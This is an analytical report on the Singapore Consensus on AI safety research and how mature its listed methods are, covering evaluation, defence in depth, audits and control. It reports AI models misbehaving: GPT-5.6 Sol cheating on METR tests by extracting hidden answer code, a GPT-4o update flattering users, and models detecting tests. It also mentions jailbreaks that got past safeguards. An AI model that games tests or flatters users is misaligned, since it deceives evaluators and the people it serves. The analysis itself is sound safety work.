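# What the Singapore Consensus says about the maturity of AI safety methods

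## What the Singapore Consensus is and how it was written

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a research agenda that lists the technical problems its contributors think scientists should work on to make AI safe. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Singapore's government brought the contributors together in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and each meeting led to an edition of the text, the first in May 2025 and the second in July 2026. More than 100 people took part each time, including university researchers, AI company staff and employees of government bodies that test AI. They sorted the research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and control after deployment, and in 2026 they made societal resilience a separate area.

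Funders and regulators of AI want to know how mature safety methods are: whether they work in tests, whether they hold up on the strongest systems and against determined attackers, and whether developers use them routinely. The Singapore Consensus comments on the state of the field in passing, but it was not written to grade methods in this way. How far readers can rely on those comments depends on who wrote them and how.

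### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

The first meeting had a diplomatic purpose as well as a scientific one. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, as saying that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The next summit, in India, was a year off, and Singapore's government chose not to wait for it. So the planners wanted to show agreement, and the word "consensus" should be read with that aim in mind.

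The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital and media industries, organised the meeting on 26 April 2025. It was part of the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a series that began in 2023. SCAI reports over 100 attendees, and its published participant list has 111 entries (SCAI, 2025). The participants came from 11 countries. The date helped attendance, because some 8,500 people were due in Singapore for a large machine-learning conference. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, thanked many in her audience for joining the research week that the government had built around that conference. She said the day's aim was to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research" (Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*).

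The meeting had five hours of discussion in one day to cover the whole of technical AI safety. The programme from SCAI (2025) opened with a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments back. The discussion sessions were ninety minutes on developing safe systems, an hour of breakout groups, ninety minutes on risk assessment and an hour on control. The finished text, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. That pace makes sense only because the participants had come to comment on a draft.

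The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. (The event page, IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, gives 17 May as the start date.) IMDA attributed the decision to reopen the text to growth in AI capabilities, the expected spread of AI agents, and a rise in misuse, including sexual imagery, scams and cyberattacks. The new edition took longer to write than the previous one and is dated July 2026. A companion report on managing the risks of agents came out with it and deals more with emerging industry practice than with research problems.

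### Who held the pen

An expert planning committee prepared a consultation draft for the 2025 edition. The committee's members were Bengio, Tegmark, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. They merged research proposals from the International AI Safety Report with other recent attempts to set priorities for the field. They then sent the draft to everyone attending the meeting and revised it over several rounds in response to comments, some written and some made at the meeting.

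*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists its eight committee members first, then Stephen Casper, Lee Wan Sie, Sören Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred, then everyone else in alphabetical order. This order suggests, but does not prove, that those four were the drafting team. Two of them, Lee and Wilfred, work for IMDA, the host agency. The list has 88 entries but only 86 people, because Lee and Wilfred each appear twice. That is fewer than the 111 on the participant list, so attending the meeting did not by itself make someone an author.

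The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so the paper commits them personally but not their employers. This applies to the civil servants and to company staff such as Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, although Davies writes of "representatives from leading AI companies".

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) record who did what for the 2026 version. They updated the 2025 text and circulated it to the participants and to a steering committee of fourteen, which included all eight members of the earlier planning committee. The new members include Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Three lead writers drafted the text: Casper, now with a Harvard affiliation, Mindermann of Cambridge, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI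 safety. Four more people coordinated the writing, two of them from IMDA. IMDA also supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat, and its Lee Wan Sie sat on the steering committee. A government agency therefore had staff at every stage of a text presented as a scientific consensus. This does not show that IMDA distorted any technical judgement, and Singapore has no leading AI developer to protect. But Singapore has said it wants to become a trusted centre for AI, and a text that all sides can sign helps it do so.

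Between the editions, the organisers also sought views from outside the conference. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited researchers, policy specialists and "concerned stakeholders" to one workshop in Singapore, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, to discuss what was working, what was missing and what the next edition should stress. Applicants did not need to have read the Consensus, but the hosts approved each registration. Thirty-eight people signed up, though it is hard to tell how much their views influenced the 2026 text.

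### What falls inside the scope

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It excludes research on AI policy and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a note that groups the research priorities under policy concerns, such as child safety and cyber misuse, though they insist that the Consensus is "not a policy document". They also write in their conclusion that technical solutions will fall far short without good policy, and that better science may not be the main thing missing.

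The Singapore Consensus uses some terms that people outside the field treat as interchangeable. An AI model is a computer program, usually built automatically by learning from data, that takes inputs and produces outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model. An AI agent can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set by training, that anyone can download and then modify.

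The difference between a model and a system matters for safety. A developer who places a filter between a model and its users makes the system safer but doesn't change the model. Someone who downloads the model's weights gets it without the filter, so a safeguard can work well while a company runs the model on its own servers and do nothing once the company releases the weights.

### An agenda beside an assessment

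The contributors drew on the International AI Safety Report, which involved some of the same people, for both editions of the Consensus. The report is an assessment that synthesises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks follow and how well current safeguards manage them. The report's second edition appeared in February 2026. The announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), credits more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The version distributed by PR Newswire (2026) adds that the UK government commissioned the report and that the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI systems, houses its secretariat. Bengio and colleagues call the Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the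 report.

The two documents differ in how they treat models' ability to detect testing. The Safety Report reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which is an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. The Consensus lists ways to address this problem: remove the cues that give a test away, design evaluations that are harder to game, and watch for suspicious behaviour during tests.

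A topic's inclusion on the list shows only that the contributors think it deserves more work. Existing methods may fail, nearly succeed, or succeed but need to become cheaper. The useful evidence about these methods is in the explanations around the list, where the contributors describe how a method currently performs.

The Singapore Consensus and the Safety Report are not independent of each other, so when both describe a method as weak, this is closer to one opinion than to two. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and is the first listed author of the Singapore Consensus. He also gave the keynote on the Safety Report at the first Singapore meeting, and the 2026 contributors include Stephen Clare, whose affiliation is the Safety Report.

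### What "consensus" meant in practice

SCAI's official page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" about which research domains matter. The organisers ran a comment process in which the writers circulated a text, took in objections and suggestions, and kept what they judged to have broad support. In their account of the 2026 process, Bengio and colleagues mention no vote or scoring of the items by participants, and they attach no statement of dissent. They acknowledge "some points of disagreement" in their conclusion but don't say who disagreed. The only disagreement they specify is that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research objectives.

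That admission is in tension with the opening pages, where the Consensus argues for "a shared, prioritised research agenda". A hundred researchers can agree that a topic deserves study without agreeing that it should be funded ahead of another. The Consensus is decent evidence that the researchers agreed on which topics belong on the list, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on which should come first.

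The missing scores also matter for questions of maturity. If each participant had rated each claim, readers could see whether 95 per cent supported it or 60. The 2026 edition says, for example, that AI auditing is "still immature", but readers know only that the writers included this remark and nobody objected strongly enough to have it removed. The lack of objection is some evidence for the remark, because the 2026 contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, who had both the knowledge and the motive to protest if the text criticised their own companies' methods unfairly. But not objecting to a sentence is different from endorsing it, and some of the hundred contributors will have read the sections on their own speciality and skimmed the rest.

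Agreement was also easier because rivals can share much of the safety work without losing much competitive advantage. Bengio and colleagues call such work an "area of mutual interest" and give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but still exchange information on aviation safety. Tegmark told Davies that the companies could share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". The agenda also includes topics on which companies and countries compete, so agreement was not easy on everything.

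### Who was missing

Bengio and colleagues concede that the contributors came from "some, but not all, parts of the world" and drafted the text in English. They add that most people have no part in the conversation, citing estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet.

There appears to be little published criticism of the Singapore guest list itself, but broader complaints about who takes part in AI safety work are easy to find. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Urvashi Aneja, founder and director of the research group Digital Futures Lab, helped launch a network of researchers from the Global South. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* records her argument that governments and companies are rapidly putting AI into health care, education and public services in Global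 South countries, while those countries have little presence in the bodies that work on its safety. She contributed to the 2026 edition three months later, but her inclusion does not resolve her complaint, which was about the whole field.

The organisers have answered in general terms. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) asked the AI community to broaden participation and said that smaller countries "should not merely be passive consumers" of technology from elsewhere. She welcomed the United Nations Development Programme, which was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials pointed to a separate exercise in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and other Asian countries tested advanced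 models against regional languages and values. That exercise produced evidence about models that an English-speaking group might have overlooked, but it did not give anyone a role in drafting the Consensus.

The gap in representation probably matters more for some questions about the maturity of methods than for others. The nationality of the person checking does not affect whether an attacker can strip a safeguard out of a downloaded model. But a narrow group may not think to ask whether a safety test works in Khmer or Swahili, although the 2026 contributors do list safety benchmarks in many languages among the work still to do. The number of countries represented rose from 11 to 13 between the two meetings.

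## How the document divides safety research, and how to read maturity from it

The Singapore Consensus sorts safety research by what a method is for and when in a system's life someone would use it. Methods that work well therefore appear beside methods that barely work, so the headings aren't much help in judging how mature a method is. The wording of the individual entries is a better guide, but it takes some care to read because the document never defines a scale.

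### The four areas and their overlaps

Risk assessment covers methods for estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which help people decide what to do. For example, a company might measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks and hold the model back if the result reaches a risk threshold (a level of measured risk or capability that triggers a required action). This area includes tests of models, outside audits, studies of AI's effects on society and research on how people might lose control of AI systems.

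Development covers building the system. Bengio and colleagues borrow the order of its steps from safety engineering. Developers first write a specification of how the system should behave, then validate it by checking that it meets the needs of users and society. Next, they build the system and verify that it meets the specification. Choosing training data and training a model to resist attacks are both part of development.

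Control means monitoring a system after its developers have built it and intervening where needed. Engineers use the word for feedback loops, such as a thermostat turning the heating on or off according to a room's temperature. For an AI system, the loop might be a second program that reads a chatbot's answers and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the user.

Societal resilience, which became a separate area in 2026 as harmful incidents multiplied, concerns the world around AI systems. It includes tracking where AI models spread and how people use them, preparing for attacks, reporting incidents and giving AI agents identities that others can check. Much of this was already in the 2025 edition, where monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and research on resilience were two of the three parts of the control area. The 2026 edition moved both out of that area and expanded them.

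Other topics moved too. Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The 2025 edition discussed the honesty of this reasoning under verification, while the 2026 edition discusses it under control. The search for the training examples behind a model's behaviour moved from verification to training data. Moving these methods did not make them better or worse, so the areas do not measure how well methods work.

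The areas also overlap. The 2025 edition showed this in a Venn diagram, with a caption that gave the example of a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, and to control if it counts as something outside the system that monitors inputs. The caption's area numbers do not match the edition's own definitions, in which risk assessment is area 1, development is area 2 and control is area 3. The 2026 text omits the caption and the example, so the mistake was never corrected.

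The bioweapons filter could still belong under either development or control. The Singapore Consensus lists content filters in its glossary among the components of an AI system, which would put the filter under development. Its chapter on control gives a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers as an example of monitoring. Both placements are reasonable. A filter that stops 95 of every 100 bioweapons questions will stop as many under either heading, but someone who counts the working methods in each area will get different totals depending on where the filter goes. A claim such as "control is more mature than development" therefore means little unless the speaker says which methods each area includes.

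Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, also fits more than one area. The 2026 edition places it under verification, but risk assessors use the same attacks to estimate how much harm a model could do. A monitor belongs to control as long as it only watches a system, but it also becomes a development tool once developers train the system on its output. Bengio and colleagues warn that this use can make the monitor less reliable.

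### What the engineering terms suggest

The terms specification, validation and verification in an AI agenda only describe the order of the work. A developer can write a specification that leaves out something important, or attempt a verification that establishes very little. The terms can suggest that AI developers know how to finish all three steps because they are standard in fields such as aviation, where an aircraft carries no passengers until engineers have done so.

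"Verification" is the term most likely to mislead. Bengio and colleagues define it as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. Both a mathematical proof and an expert's reasoned account of why a model seems safe fit this definition. The entries under the heading range from mathematical methods and red-teaming to the study of a model's internal workings and experiments modelled on human psychology.

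These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the inputs tried. If testers draw 1,000 cases at random from real use and find no failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in such use is below about 0.3 per cent. That may be good enough for a travel assistant, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. The Consensus counts both the proof and the 1,000 tests as verification, so the term alone doesn't show how mature a method is.

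A system can also pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a developer specifies that a chatbot should give answers that users approve of, and the finished chatbot flatters them. It meets its specification, but the specification was bad. Engineers use verification to check whether they built the system right and validation to check whether they built the right system, a distinction the 2026 glossary repeats. The glossary separately defines "validity" as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

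"Assurance" is broader, covering the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended. It needs specification, validation, design, implementation and verification, and an excellent technique for one step cannot make up for a poor result at another. "Alignment" research is narrower than the term suggests because, in practice, it deals with behaviour. A common definition also includes an AI system's goals and values, but Bengio and colleagues note that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. A good result from an alignment method therefore shows that a model behaved well in the situations researchers tried, but not why it did.

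### How far several weak safeguards add up

The Singapore Consensus adopts a principle called defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. When methods are immature, three mediocre safeguards may be good enough together even if none is good enough alone, provided they don't all miss the same attacks.

A chatbot might have three layers of protection: training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that screens questions and a monitor that screens answers. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely, all three will miss 0.1 per cent of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

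Now suppose the layers share a weakness, perhaps because all three were trained mostly on English examples and some attackers write in a language they handle badly. Say this defeats all three at once in 5 per cent of attacks. If each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, it misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent. The chance that all three miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5 per cent. Of 10,000 attacks, roughly 500 get through, fifty times as many as before.

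Testers would have to attack the whole system at once to notice the difference, because each layer on its own misses 10 per cent of attacks in both cases. Even if engineers fixed every other failure, the shared weakness would still let 5 per cent of attacks through. A fourth layer with the same weakness would change almost nothing, but one that missed 10 per cent of attacks for unrelated reasons would cut the share of attacks that succeed to about 0.5 per cent. An ordinary safeguard can therefore be worth adding if it fails on different attacks from the rest.

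These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues give no joint failure rate for any real set of safeguards, though they mention research that combines several control strategies and tries to estimate their combined chance of success. They add that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptably low, must cover how the components interact. Until someone measures those interactions, the number of layers is weak evidence of how safe the whole system is. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filter and the monitor, so at best only the model's own training remains.

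### Why a place on the list proves little

Scientists may ask for more research because present methods fail or because the topic is important. SCAI looked for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable", and such an area can contain both good and bad methods.

In the 2026 edition's note for policymakers, for example, Bengio and colleagues describe the science of protecting children from AI-made abuse images as "comparatively mature" but still list research priorities for it. They describe monitoring tools as simple to implement and highly useful, and still want better ones. They also treat some work as urgent because of how fast the threat is growing. They write that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, a deadline that comes from the pace of AI development as much as from the quality of today's tests.

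Being on the list would be good evidence that a method is immature only if the contributors tended to leave mature methods off. Suppose there are 100 safety methods, 60 immature and 40 mature, and the agenda includes 54 of the immature ones and 32 of the mature ones. Then 63 per cent of the listed methods (54 of 86) are immature, compared with 60 per cent of all methods, so knowing that a method is listed barely changes the chance that it is immature. Nobody has counted the real numbers, but an agenda that tries to cover the whole field will tend to give a similar result.

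The loss of a separate entry doesn't show that a problem has been solved. The 2025 edition had a separate entry on metrology, the science of measurement, which said that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. It also had one on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to see whether safety methods can detect it. The main report of the 2026 edition has no separate entry on either topic, but it doesn't say that anyone has solved these problems. The change may simply reflect a shorter list or a different arrangement.

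### The format of the 2026 entries

Judgements are easier to find in the 2026 edition than in its predecessor, where they were scattered through the text. Each of the 21 entries in the main report opens with three short notes, headed "updates", "advantages" and "challenges". In the red-teaming entry, for example, the update is that people and programs can consistently get leading models to behave harmfully, the advantage is that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities, and the challenge is that red teams sometimes miss them.

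The same heading can introduce different kinds of information, so the notes don't work as scores out of three. An update may mean that a method has improved or that the problem it addresses has got worse. The update on truthfulness covers both, since leading models now make fewer false statements but researchers have also documented cases of strategic dishonesty.

The advantages vary even more. Some describe results, as in the entry on red-teaming. Others describe how common a method is, how important its subject is or what it might achieve one day. The advantage listed for methods that put numerical limits on the chance of unsafe behaviour begins with "if successful", so it describes a hope. The advantage listed for incident response is that it is necessary, which does not show that it works well.

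Some of the challenges are limits of a particular method, such as the weakness of monitors against attackers. Others would affect any method, such as the difficulty of preparing for incidents that nobody has foreseen. A third kind are failures of organisations, some of which lack effective safety processes. More research could improve the monitors, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a company ignoring good methods that already exist.

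The format also makes entries look more alike than they are. Every entry has an advantage and a challenge, whether the method is used almost everywhere or is not yet practical on any leading system. A reader who skims the headings will see that every method is promising but difficult, without learning how mature each one is.

### Three questions to put to the wording

Bengio and colleagues call AI auditing immature and write that the practices in their companion report on agents "vary considerably in maturity". But their glossary defines terms as general as "intelligence" and not "maturity". "Immature" could mean that a method fails in tests, that it works in tests but not against attackers, or that it works but few companies use it, and a funder would respond differently to each.

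The three questions about maturity separate these meanings. The table applies them to phrases from both editions. In it, "frontier systems" means the most capable ones. The questions and answers are an outside interpretation of the Singapore Consensus, which its contributors have not endorsed, and another reader could answer some of the questions differently. Each answer is based only on the phrase itself, so "not stated" means that the phrase doesn't settle the question, even if other evidence could.

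| Phrase | What it describes | Works in tests? | Holds up on frontier systems and against attackers? | In routine use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "known to be possible" (both editions) | Secure access for outside auditors | In principle | Not stated | Not stated |
| "remains nascent" (2025) | The science of evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do | Not reliably | No | Not stated |
| "main barrier" is engineering (2025) | Controls built into computer hardware | Implied | Not stated | No |
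| "empirically effective" (2026) | Red-teaming as a way to find vulnerabilities | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| "standard but flawed" (2026) | Training models on attacks so that they resist them | Not stated | No | Yes |
| "nearly ubiquitous" (2026) | Monitoring and intervention tools | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| "yet to be translated to frontier AI systems" (2026) | Techniques that help several AI agents cooperate | Yes, on other systems | Not shown | No |
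| "not currently common or practical" (2026) | Numerical guarantees of safety for frontier systems | Not stated | No | No |

"Known to be possible" is a weak claim. It can be true even if only one team has made something work once, or if a convincing design exists only on paper. The phrase about engineering is more encouraging, because it implies that the scientific questions have answers and that the remaining work is to build the technology and fit it into existing equipment. That work can still take years, and it sometimes reveals problems that researchers had missed.

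"Standard but flawed" shows why a method need not satisfy the questions in order, first working in tests, then holding up under pressure and finally becoming routine. Developers often adopt a method before anyone has shown that it holds up, because they have a product to release and no better method available, so wide use does not prove quality. Evaluation is the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues write that tests of model capabilities are "almost ubiquitous", though far from equally rigorous, and call the field of evaluation immature in the same entry.

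Comparative claims also need careful reading. When the contributors call filtered training data the safeguard that is hardest to strip out of an open-weight model, they rank it above the alternatives, which may all be weak. "State of the art" likewise means only the best that anyone has. The phrase "comparatively mature", used for child safety, leaves unclear what the comparison is with. In the same sentence, the policy note also calls for standardisation, wider adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. So the science may be sound while the methods are too little used and, in some cases, too easy to defeat.

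One change in wording between the editions is weak evidence that methods for evaluating AI have improved. The 2025 edition says the science of evaluating capabilities and tendencies "remains nascent", while the 2026 edition says it is "not fully mature", which suggests a considerably more developed field. But a few lines later, both editions say that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", so the tests still cannot do what people most want from them. The new wording may reflect better methods, or it may just be an edit.

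This coding does not treat hopeful wording as evidence of maturity. The 2026 edition often uses "could", "might" and "if successful", which describe what a method would do if it worked. "Emerging" is harder to classify, because the contributors apply it both to practices that companies have begun to adopt and to sciences that have barely begun to produce results. When a phrase is this ambiguous, it is better to leave the answer blank than to guess.

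### What a real scale would add

Other fields grade technology more formally. The best-known scale, technology readiness levels, began at NASA and runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles behind a technology. At level 3, they have shown that its critical part can work, and at level 4, they have tested components together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber for a spacecraft part, and at level 9, the finished system has worked on a real mission.

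With a scale like this, people have to say what evidence they have. "Known to be possible" could fit level 2, 3 or 4, and a funder would need to know which to decide whether to pay for research or for engineering. Fixed levels would also let readers compare editions fairly. At present they have to guess whether "not fully mature" is better than "nascent". Gaps in the evidence would also show, because an assessor who could not name a test in a relevant environment would have to give the method a lower grade.

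The scale would need changes to suit AI safety. Attackers study AI safeguards and look for ways to break them, whereas a spacecraft part faces no such opponent and can usually stay at level 9 once it gets there. The systems under test change too, and Bengio and colleagues write that new benchmarks, or standardised tests, are regularly "gamed, and saturated", meaning that models learn to exploit them or score so high that the results are no longer very informative. A safety method can therefore become less mature without changing. Any grade would need to include a date, the kind of model tested and the strength of the attack that the method survived.

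Routine use would also need a separate grade. NASA's scale treats success in operation as the final stage, but an AI safeguard can be widely used despite its flaws. A single number would either overrate that safeguard because it is popular or hide that people depend on it.

The organisers could also survey specialists to rank research areas, asking each to score every area from 1 to 5, once for its importance and once for how well its present methods work. Separate scores would stop readers from mistaking an important topic for an immature one. The spread of scores would also show disagreement that an average hides. A method averages 3 if everyone gives it 3, but also if half the specialists give it 1 and half give it 5. In the second case the experts are deeply divided, and a funder ought to find out why. The published text would probably call the method "promising" in both cases.

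A survey of specialists would still record opinions. They may overrate the methods they work on, and most will know little about some of the areas they score. A readiness scale instead rates a method by whether it has passed a particular test, so it can correct specialists where they are wrong. A survey is more useful where no such test exists yet, which is still common in AI safety. The Singapore Consensus includes neither a survey nor a readiness scale, so readers who want to judge a method from it have to compare its wording with evidence from elsewhere.

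## Risk assessment: widely practised, but unable to rule out harm

Developers test almost every leading model before release, and the results help decide whether a system that cost billions of dollars reaches the public. Judged only by how routinely it is used, risk assessment is among the most mature parts of AI safety. It is much weaker as evidence of safety, because a test can show that a model is dangerous, but passing it doesn't show that the model is safe. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges this limit in both editions.

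### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it produces a number that people can compare across models. An auditor, often from outside the company, may combine benchmarks with hands-on testing and a check of the developer's own methods, and gives a judgement as well as numbers.

Benchmarks and audits are both unreliable when the test differs from real use. The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment. In 2026 the contributors reported consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what agents do reliably in real work. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites two explanations from the International AI Safety Report: inflated test scores, and test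 environments that differ materially from the real world. The 2026 contributors want auditors to report which version of a system they tested, which tools it had, how they drew out its abilities and what they counted as success.

In one recent case, the choice of what counted as success changed a test result more than twentyfold. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests leading models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

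METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
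|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with coding it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is also far longer than any task in the set, since it equals nearly seven working weeks and the longest tasks take a person about a day.

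METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and had not reached the level of self-improvement that OpenAI classes as critical in its safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. The method had given usable figures for weaker models but failed on this stronger one, so it is not yet reliable for frontier systems.

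### Dangerous-capability tests and risk thresholds

Some tests measure whether a model has abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as finding software flaws or planning work with a dangerous virus. Testers give the model tasks like these, and if it scores below the risk threshold, the developer treats the danger as ruled out.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score badly on such a test despite having the ability it measures. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company tested several versions saved during training and considered all their scores, since different versions did best in different fields.

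Anthropic had set benchmark levels below which it could easily rule out the need for its "level 4" protections against the risks of AI that does AI research by itself. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, but Anthropic still ruled out the need, based mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of its own employees. At those levels, the benchmarks could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though they did not show that it was. Staff opinion is weaker evidence than a test, particularly when the company wants to release the model. Anthropic describes such assessments as "difficult and subjective", and it prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid depending on them.

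Both editions of the Singapore Consensus list practical risk thresholds as a subject for research, so the contributors evidently think the question of where to set them is still open. The 2025 edition calls the science of evaluation "nascent" and the 2026 edition calls it "not fully mature", but this change looks less encouraging beside the examples they give. The 2025 edition cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 released systems, and adds that several developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

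Part of the difficulty is logical, and better tests would not remove it. Testers can try only some of the situations a model could meet, so the worst harm they find is a lower bound on the worst harm the model could do. More testing can raise that bound, but it can't rule out worse harm in the situations that remain untested.

If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, testers who try 10,000 typical conversations have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. In 100 million conversations with the public, the model will do it about 100 times, and more often if someone discovers what triggers the behaviour.

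The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls evaluations "conservatively biased" because they tend to underestimate the worst case. The phrase could mislead engineers, who normally call an estimate conservative when it overstates the danger. The paper mentions narrowing the gap by testing versions of the model that don't refuse, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its internal numbers. These methods can all uncover worse behaviour, but the result is still a lower bound on the worst case. The paper acknowledges that no established method can estimate worst-case risk with high confidence.

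Testers can also miss a problem because nobody measured it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and so had no measurement to weigh against the good results. It launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

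The trial with users was a poor check for another reason. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the training will encourage flattery and flattering answers will also score well in the trial. The experts' unease was the best evidence available, and OpenAI admits that it should have paid closer attention to it. The automated tests may have measured what they covered quite well, but they did not cover flattery.

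### What makes a measurement valid

The 2025 edition's entry on measurement listed three kinds of validity that AI tests often lack. The 2026 edition dropped the entry, but the distinctions remain useful, and the 2026 contributors still ask for better benchmarking methods.

A test has internal validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure and not some quirk of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the answer to one task out of hidden code, so a pass would have shown that the model could find the answer, not that it could write the program.

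External validity means that a test's result holds outside the test. A model may answer written questions about virology better than an expert and still be of little help to a beginner in the lab who can't tell whether the cells in a dish are healthy.

A test has construct validity if it measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure. OpenAI treated users' ratings of GPT-4o as a sign of helpfulness, but the ratings partly measured how pleasant its answers were. Construct validity is even harder to achieve for qualities such as deceptiveness or a desire for power, because researchers don't agree on what would count as an instance of them.

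Imprecise measurements also make it harder to set limits. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. METR's usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, below the limit, but the confidence interval runs up to 40 hours. A cautious regulator would have to lower the limit to allow for the error, which would restrict some models that were really below 20 hours. The 2025 contributors hoped that better measurement would reduce the need for such safety margins. They also warned against borrowing too many methods from insurance, where analysts can put a price on most losses. Those methods may overlook harms that have no obvious price or that arise when several risks interact.

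### Models that recognise tests

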